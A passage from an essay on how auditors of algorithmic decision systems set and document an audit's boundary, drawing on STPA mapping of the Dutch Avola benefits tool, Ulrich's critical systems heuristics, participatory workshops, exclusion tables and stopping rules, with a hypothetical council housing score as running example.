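According to the register, Avola only supports decisions, and the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers use this power. They might be short of time and have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation to quality-assurance staff. De Troya and colleagues describe one way the caseworker's final say could fail as a safeguard: Avola draws on an out-of-date record, the caseworker trusts Avola because it simply "implements the law", and a person entitled to benefits gets none.

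They then followed this person's attempts to put things right. A complaint would go back to the caseworker who handled the case, and perhaps nobody would compare complaints to find a pattern. An ombudsman who asked how the municipality had tested Avola would learn from its human rights assessment only that there had been "legal tests". The register confirms that this assessment exists but does not include its contents. The researchers obtained a copy. Its answer to a question about error measures was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

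These scenarios suggest where to look for harm but don't show that any occurred. The researchers had no data on caseworkers' decisions, did not interview caseworkers or claimants, and found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. How much the workshops contributed is also unclear, since the revealing answer about errors came from a document. An expert working alone with the same document might have found several of the same hazards.

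The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. One observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. A diagram can include a complaints procedure without showing what it is like to use one after losing the rent money.

### Ulrich's twelve questions

In STPA, the people who name the losses decide whose troubles count. The planning theorist Werner Ulrich calls such decisions boundary judgements, and his *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* (2005) sets out a way to question them. He starts from the idea that every proposal leaves something out and serves some people better than others. The method requires a proposal and people willing to discuss it. They answer twelve questions twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be.

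| Source of | People | Their concern | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What is the measure of success? |
| Power | Who can change the measure of success? | What resources do they control? | What is outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | How can those people escape the planners' assumptions? | How do people reconcile different ideas of improvement? |

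In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) suggest that beginners take the rows in this order. Many people find it easier to start with how things ought to be. *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a guide from the Swiss research network td-net, recommends preparing concrete questions for the case at hand. The council's auditor might ask which households cannot complete an online form.

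The gaps between the two sets of answers are often the most useful result. Suppose everyone at the council agrees that success ought to mean housing the people in greatest need, but the only figure managers report is how many days homes stand empty. Staff then have a reason to press applicants to answer offers quickly. An applicant who must first check whether a wheelchair fits through the doors may lose the home to someone who can accept the same day. This gives the auditor grounds to examine how the council makes offers, a step the first map left out.

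People without technical knowledge can also use the questions to challenge a plan. Ulrich gives the example of a new farming method in Guyana. A resident can challenge the plan by asking who has the means and skills to adopt the method, and whether the plan will serve only those people, without having to prove the experts' forecasts wrong. The planners then have to defend an assumption they may not have noticed.

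But the method does not identify the right boundary, and a manager can answer all twelve questions candidly without changing anything. Ulrich warns against treating it as a step-by-step technique, recommends combining it with other methods, and leaves the final choice to legitimate democratic decision-making.

### Scoping with the people affected

An auditor can also ask the people a system affects to help set the questions. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search results, includes a session plan that other auditors could reuse. The researchers held three workshops, with four, nine and eight participants. In a 20-minute introduction, participants practised by checking TikTok's documents against an EU rule that platforms must explain their recommendations in plain language. They then identified the standards they wanted to apply, carried out four search tasks, and mapped the effects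 together.

The council's auditor could hold a workshop where applicants fill in the housing form, list what they would expect of a fair service, and describe what happened after they applied. Applicants might mention that anyone who turns down a home loses priority for a year, even if the home was unsuitable. The software has nothing to do with this rule, and staff may be too used to it to think of mentioning it. The workshop would produce a list of standards and questions for the auditor to test.

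The findings depend on who attends and how the organisers run the session. *Queering the Audits* (2026) recruited 16 people from a single conference and gave them 30 minutes to analyse invented cases of harm to queer communities. The paper acknowledges that its worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar findings, and that without a comparison with an ordinary audit, it cannot show that participation reveals harms that technical audits miss. The Dutch mapping study also lacks this comparison.

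Participants often join after someone else has chosen the topic and method, and *FairFare* (2025) tries to answer this criticism. Its researchers spent 18 months with a Colorado labour union deciding what to study and building a tool to collect data from rideshare drivers. Some organisers thought a 2023 bill had failed because they were underprepared for negotiations with the platforms. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay, drivers helped to write the research questions, and the researchers based their measures on drivers' concerns instead of using existing formal ones. These measures make the results more useful to drivers but harder to compare with other audits.

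Few commissioned auditors have 18 months, but they can hold one workshop before signing the contract, while the questions can still change.

### Writing down what the audit left out

Once the auditor has settled the boundary, they should tell readers where it lies in a scope statement. The statement should specify the software version, the dates and the decisions examined, and list the exclusions. Wilson and colleagues published such a list for pymetrics. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists dead ends, the parts of the platform that the researchers could not examine because they had only some of its code. Internal auditors could fill many such gaps by asking the engineers.

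A list of exclusions is more useful if it also states who asked for each one and what readers therefore cannot conclude. The council's auditor might write:

| Left out | Reason | At whose request | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's source code | Trade secret | The vendor | That the software calculates scores as its manual describes |
| People who never applied | The council has no records of them | The auditor, for lack of time | That the system reaches everyone in need |
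| Offers before 2025 | Officers did not log changes to scores | Nobody; the data do not exist | That treatment has improved or worsened |
| Whether to allocate homes by score | Councillors had already decided | The council | That scoring is a legitimate way to allocate homes |

The third column would have settled much of the argument about HireVue, where outsiders could not find out who had kept the audit narrow. But an auditor can list only the exclusions they know about, and the council can still quote the main finding without the table. The auditor can make quoting the finding alone harder by putting the most important exclusion in the same sentence. The report could state that disabled households on the list received offers as quickly as others with equal need, but that the audit did not cover people who never applied. That exclusion matters because some disabled people may have been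 unable to use the online form.

Disclosing an exclusion is honest, but it doesn't make up for leaving out the main problem. If applicants' chief complaint is about the form, an audit that excludes the form is not much use to them, even if the auditor records the exclusion carefully.

### Settling facts or opening up concerns

Auditors can use these methods to settle matters of fact or to open up matters of concern, a distinction Geiger and colleagues draw. To settle matters of fact, an auditor tests a system against a fixed standard, and critics are supposed to drop their objections if the system passes. An auditor who opens up matters of concern helps people keep asking what the problem is, who should answer for it and whether the standard was the right one. Settling matters of fact depends on agreement about the standard and the system's use, which Geiger and colleagues did not find in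 any of their four cases.

Geiger and colleagues judge each case in two ways. Only Gender Shades "worked" by the usual test of whether an audit satisfied people's concerns. But they conclude that three of the four cases built the public's capacity to hold technology and institutions to account. They give COMPAS only partial credit, because it led to far more research on fairness measures than to efforts at accountability.

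Almost anything can pass this second test. ShotSpotter's secrecy counts towards success because it motivated activists, and the pymetrics audit counts because the controversy over its independence led a conference to change its policies. More seriously, an organisation cannot fail an inquiry that has no fixed criteria, so it may never have to change anything. The council could hold ten public meetings about its housing score, publish every objection and carry on as before. As Jin and colleagues stress, an audit belongs to a wider process in which the audited organisation faces consequences or must act on the results.

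Geiger and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. When they consider the complaint that open-ended inquiry is less efficient than standard methods, they reply "precisely", because they regard the demand for speed and scale as part of the problem. This defends the slowness of open-ended inquiry but does not show that it can hold anyone to account. A better answer is their proposal that the US Federal Trade Commission collect code, records of internal debates and testimony from people affected, and make them available to anyone. Campaigners and courts could then act on the evidence, although someone would still have to set a standard before anyone could be found to have breached it.

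An auditor can combine the two aims by keeping the questions open at first and fixing the criteria before seeing the results. After the workshop, the council and its auditor might agree that disabled households should wait, on average, no more than four weeks longer than others whom a panel, without seeing the scores, judges to have equal need. Some concerns, such as whether the form is humiliating, have no sensible threshold. For these, the council could commit to publishing a reasoned reply within 60 days, and missing the deadline would count as a failure.

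### What auditors of whole systems do in practice

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 that qualified. The audits cover connections between components of one system, between a system and its environment, and between two or more AI systems. In the council's case, these might be the transfer of data from the form to the score, an officer's use of the score, and the transfer of medical letter summaries from a chatbot to the scoring software.

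About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. In total, the documents assess 33 qualities, most often technical performance, which 69% assess. Only four (6.9%) assess oversight, meaning whether someone clearly has the authority to make decisions and uses it. So even researchers who set out to look beyond the model rarely examine the people in charge. Some claim to audit a system but measure only the model, as in one study of skin cancer detection software.

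The review also shows what makes wide audits difficult:

- **Access:** The parts of a system often belong to different organisations, but only about a quarter of the documents explicitly involve outside vendors. Nearly three-quarters use an internal approach. As Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, outside researchers depend on companies' goodwill and sometimes see only documentation.
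- **Comparability:** The documents contain more than 28 approaches, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Two auditors could examine the same system and produce reports with little in common.
- **Responsibility:** Nearly two-thirds describe joint audits, often without making clear who leads or who answers for the result. Most lack an independent external auditor.

Blame can also spread within the audited organisation. If a household loses a home because of a late score, the vendor can blame the officer who did not correct it, the officer can cite the signature rule, and the manager can point to the vendor's monthly update. The auditor can counter this by naming who can fix each problem, which the STPA map already shows.

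Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, so they probably missed work by industry and community groups. They searched in November 2024, so they also missed later work, including Galdón-Clavell's audit of the Barcelona employment agency. The field is young, and their figures may already be out of date.

### When to stop

An auditor can always find a reason to include one more thing. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) extends the boundary to the natural environment, including carbon emissions from training large models and water pollution linked to cloud computing. Rakova and Dobbe also want auditors to consider who has the power to set the boundary. These are serious matters, but an auditor who pursued all of them for one council's housing score might never finish. Ulrich and Reynolds recognise only one "stop signal", which rules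 out indifference and intolerance towards other people's boundaries. That is good advice for a discussion, but it does not tell an auditor when to stop collecting evidence.

An auditor should include a part of the system if a plausible change in it could change the answer to the audit's question. The auditor should apply this test to final outcomes. For example, officers might change only 100 of the 5,000 scores in a year, or 2%. If 60 of the households affected each receive one of the 400 homes, then 15% of lettings go to households whose scores officers changed, and the auditor should include the officers.

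The auditor can stop interviewing when new interviews no longer add a component or a possible failure to the map. This works only if the people interviewed have different roles. After five managers in a row have added nothing new, the first applicant may still mention the penalty for turning down a home.

The auditor can also stop tracing a cause when they reach a factor that nobody answerable for the system can change. The council cannot end a national housing shortage, so the auditor can note the shortage and stop there. The vendor's monthly update stays within the audit, even if council staff insist that they cannot control it, because the council chose the vendor and can renegotiate the contract.

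Auditors will often run out of time and money before any of these tests settles the boundary. They should therefore deal with the most consequential parts first and record the rest in the scope statement. They should also write down the stopping rule before seeing the results, because an auditor who chooses it afterwards can stop at whatever point suits the client.
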